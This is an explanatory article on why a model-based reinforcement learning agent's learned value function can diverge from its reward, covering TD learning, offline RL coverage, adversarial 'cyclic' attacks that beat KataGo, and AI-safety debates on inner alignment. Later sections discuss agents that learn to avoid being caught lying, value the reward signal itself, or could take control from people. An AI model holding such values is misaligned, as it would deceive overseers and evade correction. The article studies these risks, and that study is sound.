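# How a learned value function can diverge from the reward function it is trained on in model-based reinforcement learning agents

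## Reward, value and the parts of a model-based agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each time step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Programmers choose it before training starts, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over the long run.

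Many model-based agents use experience to learn a value function, or critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given situation. They also learn a model of their environment. Such an agent uses the model to predict the outcomes of various actions, rates those outcomes with the value function, and acts on the plan with the highest rating. The reward function itself plays little or no part in this choice. If the value function forecasts reward badly, the agent can therefore carry out its plan well and still reach an outcome that earns little reward.

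### Reward, return and true value

A state is the agent's situation at one time step. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions; since the rule may involve chance, π(a|s) stands for the probability of action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward. For a task that ends, a plain sum will do, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a starting state in just this way, as the expected sum of rewards up to a final step. For a task that may go on forever the plain sum can be infinite, so the usual practice is to shrink each reward according to how long the agent has to wait for it:

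$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best, even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each. The quick loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second. The slow loop gives 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. Always taking the quick loop has a return of 1/(1 − γ²), and always taking the slow loop has a return of 2γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 these are about 5.3 and 9.5, so the slow loop is better. The quick loop is better when γ is below 0.5.

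A true value function gives the expected return from each state, and it always refers to some way of behaving. Under a policy π it is

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

while V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s. Many algorithms work with a close relative, the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

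A common textbook example, a grid of 25 squares, shows how much a state's value depends on the policy. The agent moves one square at a time and receives a reward of −1 for bumping into the edge. Any action in one particular square of the top row gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent four squares down, to the bottom row; another square gives a reward of 5. With γ = 0.9, the square that gives 10 is worth only 8.8 to an agent that moves at random, because random moves along the bottom row often hit the edge. An agent that walks straight back up collects the 10 every five steps, so the square is worth 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4, to that agent. Both values are correct, so a claim that a learned value is wrong must specify the policy and the discount factor.

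Returns have a recursive structure: the return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy,

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

where p is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. The value of a state is the average reward on the next step plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands. For the best policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices:

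$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,\bigr]$$

With finitely many states and γ below 1, each of these equations has exactly one solution. An agent that knew V* could act optimally by looking only one step ahead. It would add the reward on that step to the discounted value of the state it would reach, then take the action with the highest total. But agents usually have to estimate value functions, because most problems of interest can't be solved exactly. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and outside board games the probabilities p are usually unknown.

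### Learning values one step at a time

A simple example has two states, A and B, and a goal. The agent starts in A, moves to B, and then moves to the goal, where the episode ends. The move from A to B gives a reward of 0, and the move from B to the goal gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the true values are V(B) = 10, because the reward on the next step is not discounted, and V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

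Temporal-difference (TD) learning finds these numbers from experience. After each step from a state s to a state s′ with reward r, the agent changes its estimate for s:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\bigr]$$

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the rule as a way of solving the Bellman equation from samples, using one observed step in place of the average over p, which the agent cannot compute. The method is named after the difference in brackets, which is between the current estimate and one that looks one step further ahead.

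Initially, V(A) = V(B) = 0 and α = 0.5. The first step of the first episode leaves V(A) at 0 because the reward and V(B) are both 0. The step from B into the goal gives a reward of 10, and the goal's value is 0 because the episode ends there, so V(B) rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. In the second episode, V(B) is already 5 when the agent steps from A, so V(A) becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. V(B) then moves halfway from 5 towards 10, reaching 7.5.

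| Episodes | V(B), TD | V(A), TD | V(A), learning from full returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 7.88 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 7.31 | 8.72 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 8.90 | 8.99 |

The last column shows Monte Carlo learning, in which the agent waits until the episode ends and then moves V(A) halfway toward the return it actually received, which is 9 every time. TD learning is slower here because the training target for A contains the estimate for B, so A cannot be right until B is. After n episodes of TD learning, V(A) falls short by 9(n + 1)/2ⁿ. Training an estimate on other estimates is called bootstrapping. On this chain it only slows learning, because B learns directly from a real reward and A learns from B.

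In exchange, TD learning lets the agent learn at every step, including in tasks that never end. It also needs less memory. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that TD learning stores one number per state, whereas an explicit model of how states follow one another under the policy needs one per pair of states. With a thousand states, TD learning stores a thousand numbers and the model stores a million.

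A table with one entry per state is impractical for backgammon or for a robot with a camera, so agents in such problems estimate values with a neural network instead. Each update adjusts the network's weights, which changes the estimated values of many states at once, including states the agent has never visited.

### The parts of the agent and three ways to combine them

A model-based agent has a world model, a learned value function and some procedure for choosing actions, which may be a planner, a learned policy or a mixture of the two. The world model predicts the next state and usually the next reward too. A typical planner imagines H steps ahead and gives each plan the score

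$$\hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1} \hat r_H + \gamma^H \hat V(\hat s_H)$$

where the hats mark learned estimates. The predicted rewards cover the first H steps, and the learned value at the end covers everything after that.

In the two-state chain, the stored value of A is 2.25 after two episodes. An agent looking one step ahead from A computes 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, much closer to the true value of 9. With an accurate model and two steps of lookahead, it computes exactly 9 without using the learned values. However, few real tasks end within the planning horizon. At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the final value keeps 97% of its weight, so almost all of any error in it enters the scores used to choose a plan.

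**Tree search.** DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given their rules. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) divides MuZero's model into three functions. The representation function turns observations into a latent state, which is an internal list of numbers. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a reward. The prediction function takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy prior, which is a first guess at which actions to search.

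Before each move MuZero runs many simulations through a growing tree of imagined actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a simulation into four phases:

- Selection: starting from the present state, the search follows the action with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a) at every branching point. Q is the value that the search has found so far, and U is a bonus for actions that the prior favours or that the search has rarely tried.
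- Expansion: on reaching a new node, the search uses the learned model to add it to the tree.
- Evaluation: the learned value function supplies a value for the new node.
- Backup: that value travels back along the path and changes the Q of every action on it.

The results of the search then become training targets for the policy and the value function. The updated value function guides later searches.

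MuZero's model does not have to reproduce what the board looks like. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025), which applies this kind of agent to exact combinatorial optimization, notes that training pushes the model to keep only the information most relevant for estimating future policy and value. MuZero's successors include EfficientZero (2021), which needs far less play to learn Atari games, and EfficientZero V2 (2024), which also handles continuous actions. Gumbel MuZero (2022) changed the search rule to work better with fewer simulations.

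**Short plans with a value at the end.** A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a planner cannot list its actions as branches. TD-MPC2 (2023), by Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang, instead samples many short action sequences. It runs each one through a latent world model, for three steps by default, and scores it with the formula above, using an action value for the last term. It then shifts its sampling toward the sequences that scored well and repeats the process. The agent carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again. With the default setting, only the learned value accounts for rewards from the fourth step onward. The same group's Newt (2025) extends the design to a single agent that learns hundreds of control tasks and takes language instructions.

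Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, chooses actions by running a learned policy, without planning. Its world model learns from real experience. To train the policy, the agent starts from states it has actually visited and runs the policy inside the model, for 15 steps at a time in DreamerV3 (2023). The critic learns mainly from these simulated sequences, using its own estimate for the return after the last step, and the policy shifts toward actions that lead to higher estimated returns. A value error therefore affects behaviour through what the policy has already learned, whereas in MuZero and TD-MPC2 it enters a new calculation at every move. Dreamer 4 (2025) trained its Minecraft policy entirely inside a model learned from recorded play.

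The designs also differ in what the world model learns to predict. Murphy places Dreamer among models that predict observations, and TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, among models that predict other targets.

### What a correct value function is

For all these agents, the value error at a state is the learned value minus the true value. In the sense that matters for behaviour, a learned value function diverges from the reward function when these errors are large in situations where the agent relies on the estimates and do not shrink in the ordinary course of training. Theorists also use "diverge" more narrowly, for estimates that grow without limit during training. Such growth produces large errors, but errors can also be large when the estimates stay bounded.

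The size of a value error alone is a poor guide to how much harm it does, because a planner chooses by comparing plans. Overestimating every state's value by 3 doesn't change the ranking of plans of equal length, so the agent behaves as before, but if only one state's value is 3 too high, the agent may take a longer route to reach that state.

For the kind of agent that worries AI-safety researchers, this standard was stated properly only after a debate. Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) sketches how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, might come out of research like MuZero. The agent he imagines has a world model, a value function and a planner, all of which keep learning while the agent is in use. The first version of the post said the problem was that the value function might differ from the reward function, and added that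 it certainly would.

Abram Demski, another AI-safety researcher, replied that the learned value function should of course differ from the reward function. He said it ought to solve the Bellman equation defined by the reward function and the world model or, more ideally, by the reward function and the actual world. In his example, an agent is rewarded for being high up. Near the top of a slide, the reward is high but the value is very low, because the agent will soon be at the bottom.

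Suppose the reward at each step equals the agent's height, and γ = 0.9. At the top of the slide, the agent gets 5 now and 0 at every later step, so the position has a value of 5. On a low platform, it gets 2 now and can stay there, so the position has a value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A value function that copied the reward function would send the agent to the slide, even though the platform has the higher value.

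Byrnes at first defended his wording by distinguishing two extremes. At one extreme, the planner imagines a very long future and the value function rates all of it, so the value function should behave much like the reward function. At the other, the agent imagines nothing and the value function rates the present state or action, so it should estimate the reward to come. He thinks people do both. Someone may put on their shoes while picturing the candy they will eat ten minutes later. After enough trips to the candy store, putting on the shoes can become appealing in itself, even when they don't picture the candy.

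Demski did not accept that this brought the two functions together. Given the imagined candy trip, a reward function returns a number for each moment, with a high one during the eating, while a value function returns a single number for the whole trip. That single number should also account for the slump after the sugar wears off, even though the imagined trip ends before then. And if an agent could imagine the whole future and look up the rewards in it, it could add them up and would not need a separate value function.

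Byrnes replied to this last point that an agent usually cannot look up future rewards. If the reward depends on whether a person will be pleased, the agent has to predict that too, which is why the plan score above contains predicted rewards. But he agreed that he had carelessly switched between reward and summed reward, and he changed the post to warn that the value function might differ from "the (sum of the) reward function".

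Demski was right about the standard, and with the correction the two hardly disagree about it. His aside about the actual world is important because the world model can be wrong. Suppose the model predicts that B always leads to the goal, but half the attempts from B end with no reward. A value of 10 for B then satisfies the Bellman equation exactly inside the model, but the true value is 5. The agent receives its rewards in the world, not in the model, so the world has to be the standard for judging its values.

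The discussion then turned to how close the learned value function must be to the true one. Demski suggested that a good average is too weak a test, and that the function's predictions should never be catastrophically bad, or only with very low probability. He tried to express this as a distance, requiring the learned function to be closer to the true one than any altered version with catastrophic consequences is, though he called this formula a bit lame. Byrnes doubted that closeness was the right thing to measure. He considered an agent that does nothing whenever all its options score below zero, and whose value function always gives catastrophic actions a negative score. Such an agent might be safe even if the rest of its values were badly off. So, at least in principle, an agent can be safe without an accurate value function, and value error measures only accuracy.

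### Two functions with different inputs

The correction did not affect another of Byrnes's claims, that the reward function and the value function take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever input its programmers chose. It might check whether someone is pressing a button on a remote control, compare an answer with the solution to a math problem, or run camera images through a trained classifier. The value function's input is the world model's latent variables, which in Byrnes's agent amount to learned concepts.

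Each function can therefore apply to things the other does not. A pattern in the sensory data might trigger reward although the agent has no concept of it. The agent would find the pattern rewarding on encountering it, but could not like it or plan to bring it about beforehand. Conversely, a person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which a reward function that checks for a button press does not evaluate. One reader commented that deliberation blurs the boundary, since someone who has played one sport can imagine a new game and form an opinion of it. Byrnes's claim then needs qualifying, because the value function covers both the agent's existing concepts and what it can build from them.

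Demski thought that assigning values to individual concepts suits neural networks poorly, because a network more naturally computes a single value from a whole vector of activations. Byrnes conceded the point and made a weaker claim, that the same camera image can lead to different values depending on whether the network represents it as a woman differentiating both sides of an equation or as a woman writing funny symbols.

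The difference in inputs does not by itself prove Byrnes's conclusion that the two functions must be misaligned. Demski's reply applies here too: the functions have different types in almost any design, but a correct value function is still well defined. The mismatch does harm in a narrower case, when the agent's internal representation leaves out something that future reward depends on. Suppose two situations produce the same latent state, but their true values are 9 and 1. The value function has to give both the same number. The best compromise is 5, which is off by 4 in each case, and in general the larger error is at least half the gap between the true values. More training of the value function cannot lower this minimum unless the representation changes. Some designs are more exposed to this problem than others. In Murphy's diagram of a general agent, for instance, the agent computes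 its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, so reward and value can draw on the same information.

Byrnes's view was roughly that values do sometimes approach summed reward as training goes on, but not reliably. He named five possible obstacles: rewards that fit several value functions, credit assigned to the wrong cause, desires within one value function that conflict until some prevail, changes in the agent's concepts that leave an old goal without a clear meaning, and interference by the agent with its training signals.

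All five concern the step from reward to value. Another gap can open earlier, between what the designers want and the reward function they write. A robot rewarded for a clean-looking floor may learn values that predict its reward accurately and still push the dirt under the carpet, because the reward function itself is wrong. Safety researchers call the match between reward and intention "outer alignment", and Byrnes uses "inner alignment" for the match between value and summed reward. Either can fail without the other, and one failure can hide the other, as when a badly trained robot never discovers that it can push dirt under the carpet. Byrnes doubts that the distinction helps much in finding solutions, since some of the approaches he considers most promising, such as reading an agent's goals off its internal representations, would address both gaps at once. But the distinction is hard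 to do without when diagnosing a failure, because a better reward function may not help an agent whose values don't match the reward function it already has.

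## Situations the value function was never trained on

A value network usually learns by reducing its average squared error over the states in its training data, so each state counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose an agent spends one step in a million in some region of its environment, where the learned value is too high by 100. The region adds 100²/1,000,000 = 0.01 to the average. An error of 0.1 in every other state adds about the same amount, so correcting the small errors reduces the average about as much as correcting the large one.

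Suppose the value function overestimates the states in some region by 100. With γ = 0.99 and three steps of lookahead, a plan that ends in that region scores about 97 too high, and the agent may choose it for that reason alone. If the training data never include the region, errors there add nothing to the average training error, and the value there is whatever the network happens to produce.

### What a low training error guarantees

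Theorists measure this problem with a ratio. Let μ(s) be the share of the training data that comes from state s, d(s) the share of its time that the agent spends in s when it is in use, and e(s) the value error. Then

$$\sum_s d(s)\,e(s)^2 \;\le\; C \sum_s \mu(s)\,e(s)^2, \qquad C = \max_s \frac{d(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

The number C, called the concentrability coefficient, equals 1 when the agent meets the same mix of states in use as in training. If the agent spends half its time in the rare region, C is 0.5/0.000001 = 500,000, and the bound on the average squared error is 500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000. The bound is exact here, since half of 100² is also 5,000. An average squared error as low as 0.01 in training is therefore compatible with one of 5,000 in use, which is a root-mean-square error of about 71. If the training data contain no examples from the region, C is infinite and the bound places no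 limit on the error.

The coverage an agent needs depends on which policies it has to evaluate. *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction* (2021) notes that C is finite under every possible policy only if the data have some chance of including every action in every state the agent could reach, a condition few datasets come close to meeting. A weaker condition is that the data cover the states and actions of the best policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that this weaker condition is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset. The data needed to get close to the best policy grow in proportion to C when it is finite, but when it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

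That result treats each state separately. Good coverage may not be enough when a learner has to generalise from some states to others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a learner choosing among candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. The paper argues that, even with a finite coefficient, no algorithm can reliably evaluate a policy from a reasonable number of samples in every such problem.

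### How errors reach familiar states

Bootstrapping can carry an error in the estimated value of an untried action into the estimates for states with plenty of data. The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded experience and cannot gather more.

In the earlier chain, A leads to B and B leads to a goal worth 10. Suppose the recordings contain thousands of moves from A to B, and that in B the recorded agent always walked to the goal. A second action was also available in B. It is worthless, but the network estimates its value at 50. Q-learning, a common form of TD learning, trains each action value toward the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state. For the move from A to B, this target is 0.9 × 50 = 45, although the correct value is 9.

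The network can match the target of 45 perfectly, so the training loss doesn't reveal the error. More recordings of the move from A to B don't help, since they all produce the same target. The network then learns a value of 40.5 for a state one step before A, and the error spreads back along the chain in the same way. A bad target is more likely when there are many untried actions, because the target uses the highest value and one large overestimate is enough to set it. An agent that was free to act would go to B, try the second action and find that it was worthless, unless it had some reason to avoid the experience.

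*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) called this extrapolation error and criticized existing algorithms for choosing actions by their learned values without considering how accurate those values were. Its remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, uses a second network to propose actions resembling the recorded ones, and the agent chooses among these. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) then compared several methods on Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. The existing methods did worse than the policy that had produced the data. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning beat them all, and the strongest methods were also the ones with stable value estimates. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if extrapolation error were causing the poor results.

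### Pessimism and its cost

Another remedy is to leave the agent's choices open and lower the values of unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (2020) does so by adding a penalty to the usual loss for each recorded state:

$$\alpha\,\Bigl(\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The first term is close to the highest action value in the state, and the second is the average value of the actions in the data. In B these are about 50 and 10, so the penalty is about 40α, and training can reduce it by lowering the value of the untried action. Once that value drops below 10, the target for the move from A to B is correct again. The penalty is then less than 0.7α, so lowering the value further reduces the penalty only slightly.

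The agent will also avoid an untried action that is actually worth 50. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the resulting loss for a related method, which subtracts a penalty from each value estimate. The agent's return falls short of the best possible by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. If that path has 20 steps and each carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent may lose up to 20. Pessimism therefore loses little return when the recorded behaviour was already close to the best, but it can lose much more when the data barely cover the best behaviour. *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (2024) limits how much the learned policy may visit unseen states and actions, and its guarantee also depends on how good the recorded behaviour was and how much data there is.

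A pessimistic value function is designed to underestimate the value of untried actions. If such an action has an expected return of 50 and a learned value of 9, the value error is −41. Designers accept these errors because they keep the agent close to the states and actions in its training data, whereas overestimates would lead it away from them.

More recent theory has relaxed the need for coverage without removing it. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) studies learners that share one internal representation across many tasks, and its error bounds still grow with the mismatch between the data and the states that matter. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) questions whether the penalty is necessary. It assigns probabilities to the world models that could explain the data, and its coverage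 condition averages over those models, whereas the usual pessimistic analysis has to allow for the worst one. The paper proves that the averaged condition is never harder to meet and is sometimes strictly easier, though the averaged coverage coefficient still has to be finite.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

An agent that generates its own experience can visit states it overvalues and correct its estimates, but it may still overvalue states it doesn't visit. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it.

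Divergence between value and reward is unusually easy to isolate in Go. The reward is winning, so KataGo's learned value is its estimated probability of winning, which can be compared with the game's result. KataGo mainly learns this value estimate and a policy that suggests moves. Unlike MuZero, it searches with the known rules of the game, so its errors cannot come from a learned world model.

The researchers trained each adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not inspect the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

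The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new adversary forms a group that KataGo surrounds, then encircles the surrounding stones. Those stones form a ring, and KataGo misses many chances to save them before the adversary captures them all.

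This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes KataGo more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo don't come from being good at Go.

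KataGo's value estimates during these games were badly wrong. For most of a typical game, it put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, though in some games it swung wildly first. Search helps when it reaches the capture, because the calculation then includes the loss of the ring. When the capture is further away, the search ends in positions that the network also misjudges, so averaging their values does not correct the error.

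KataGo's value estimate learns from games between copies of KataGo, and a copy might never attack the cyclic group. Part of the 99% estimate may therefore be accurate for self-play and wrong only against this opponent. KataGo's search has a similar weakness, because it uses KataGo's own policy to decide which of the opponent's replies to focus on. The estimate is still not useful in a game where the opponent does attempt the capture. Self-play alone was slow to correct it, perhaps because cyclic groups seldom arise there and their misjudged values therefore carry little weight in the training average.

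People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

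### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. This worked well against the original attack. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, even without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, the adversary began to win again, still by capturing a ring.

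Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One consisted of nine rounds of training in which a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved copy. In each round, 18% of the copy's training games were against the adversary. The other defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might evaluate the safety of groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. The researchers therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

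The first row below comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
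| KataGo copy after nine rounds | Cyclic, with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo copy after nine rounds | Cyclic, with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

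The defences had some effect. When searching 256 positions per move, the copy that went through nine rounds won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had trained against. The attack that won 81% of games against it won only 4% when the copy searched 4,096 positions per move. But that attack took less than 5% as much compute to train as the copy did. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that the hard part is defending against attacks nobody has found yet. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, which limited how many the copy could train on.

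The vision transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause. The original adversary, trained without playing the transformer, still won 2.5% of its games against it. The researchers suspect self-play, since playing only equally strong copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. The network's architecture may still matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining transformer blocks with the residual blocks common in Go programs defends better against the cyclic adversary than a purely residual one.

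*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of these results, asks whether KataGo almost has the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or misjudges a huge range of positions. The later experiments favour the second possibility. Successive adversaries found new rings, and the differences between these rings hardly matter to a human defender. Training on one variant did not teach the networks the general pattern, which a novice can learn from a short explanation.

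KataGo's public training run had produced about 95 million games by mid-2026, and a strong new network had joined it in April. KataGo's ratings have kept improving, but they come only from matches between KataGo networks, so they can rise without any improvement against a different kind of opponent. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's interview with KataGo's creator, still lists circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with.

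The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap. Computer analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning before the deciding game began, and he won it with calm territorial play. He could have won that game without KataGo misjudging its position, whereas the cyclic attack beats KataGo even after giving it nine stones.

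### Situations that nobody can sample

The Go researchers could play the losing games, record them and train on them. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post about model-based agents, argues that safety researchers will lack this option in the cases that matter most. In its example, a chatbot's critic learns to predict human ratings, and the chatbot looks for replies that the critic scores highly. Such an agent should get high reward in situations like those in training. But nobody can safely test how an agent capable of taking control from people will behave when it has the chance, because a failure would leave people unable to correct it. The post calls the move from training into such situations the distributional leap.

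The training data contain no examples of the dangerous situations, so C, as defined above, is infinite, and a low training error guarantees nothing about the critic's accuracy in them. Another concern in the post is that a more capable agent has more options. Even if a critic ranks a helpful reply above everything else the agent could do during training, that is little evidence of what it would rank highest among far more possibilities. If the critic has learned a collection of patterns that happen to correlate with reward, the author guesses that its top-ranked outcome would look strange to people. It might, for instance, be a universe full of text that loosely resembles helpful conversation. The author acknowledges that this is speculative and thinks the result could also be a somewhat distorted version of the intended values.

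However, neural networks often generalise well beyond their data, and Go provides evidence of this too. The game has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, while KataGo's public run has generated fewer than five billion rows of training data. Almost every position in the middle of a new game is one that KataGo has never seen, yet it plays superbly. So although an infinite ratio means that a guarantee is missing, it doesn't mean that failure is likely.

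*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) defines a coefficient that measures how much candidate value functions' violations of the Bellman equation can grow between the training data and the situations in use. Suppose each task lasts one step, its value is proportional to some quantity x, and every candidate value function is also proportional to x. The learner then only has to find the right multiple. If all its data have x = 1, an error of 0.1 there becomes an error of 1 at x = 10. The squared error grows by a factor of 100, so the coefficient is finite even though the data contain nothing at x = 10. This guarantee comes from assuming that values are proportional to x, so it fails if they are not.

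The disagreement is mostly about how tightly training constrains a value function in new situations. One reader of the post argued that the world model has an advantage because it learns from rich observations, such as whole images, while the critic learns from a single number at a time. Another replied that these numbers can carry a great deal of information over the course of training if a capable judge supplies them in varied situations. More varied training has also changed what agents pursue in CoinRun, a simple video game. The post acknowledges that today's language models start from human text and have no separate critic trained from scratch, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. Its author expects the influence of human text to weaken as reinforcement learning plays a larger part.

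KataGo's value estimates held up in an enormous number of new positions but failed on a pattern that amateurs can handle, so its record does not support a confident prediction of either success or failure. Years of ordinary use did not reveal the failure, which came to light only when an opponent searched for it. A planner also searches, though for plans with high values, and some designs steer it away from states whose values may be too high.

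## Different value functions that fit the same rewards

KataGo misjudged positions that self-play rarely produced. A value function can also go wrong because all its training situations share some feature. If the coin in a video game always lies at the far end of the level during training, a value function that responds to the coin and one that responds to the end of the level will both predict every reward correctly, so the rewards don't determine which one the agent learns.

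Discussions of this problem often run together three claims:

- Many value functions agree with a finite history of rewards and disagree about other situations.
- Many reward functions give the same value function.
- Many reward functions give the same best policy.

All three claims are true, but only the one about finite histories explains how a learned value function can diverge from a given reward function. The other two are about which rewards could explain an agent's values or behaviour. They matter to anyone who tries to infer those rewards, or who takes good behaviour as evidence of accurate values.

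### From rewards to values

With complete information the ambiguity disappears, because the Bellman equation has only one solution. To see why, suppose V and W both satisfy it for the same policy, the same rewards and the same dynamics, meaning the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards:

$$V(s) - W(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[V(s') - W(s')\bigr]$$

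Let m be the largest gap between V and W in any state. The right-hand side is γ times an average of such gaps, so its size is at most γm. So m ≤ γm. Since γ is below 1, m must be 0, which means V and W are the same function.

A finite history leaves some rewards and transitions unobserved, and different ways of filling these gaps can produce different value functions. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes compares negative reward for lying with negative reward for getting caught lying. Suppose an overseer detects every lie during training and gives a reward of −10 each time. A value function that penalizes lying and one that penalizes detection both fit this history. If the agent later considers a lie that would bring a reward of 3 and go undetected, the first function rates it at 3 − 10 = −7 and the second at 3.

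Which value function is right depends on the reward function. If the overseer's judgement determines the reward, an undetected lie is not penalized and its true value is 3. The agent that dislikes lying then has the value error, although its designers would probably prefer it. If the overseer misses some lies during training, the history will also contain unpunished lies. These fit only the dislike of being caught, so more data would favor the agent that the designers would probably not choose.

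Byrnes's other example is an agent that values the reward signal itself. This value function fits every possible reward history, because the history consists of that signal. One that values the task fits only as long as the signal tracks the task, so a malfunction that gave reward for nothing would count against it. Demski said in the comments that he found it difficult to see what evidence would rule out the interpretation that the signal is what matters, and he hesitated to make rewards the only kind of feedback. Byrnes had argued that an agent could come to value the signal but need not, just as some people are hedonists and others aren't. Both can be right, since many value functions may fit the history and the agent's values depend on which one the learning algorithm produces.

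### From values back to rewards

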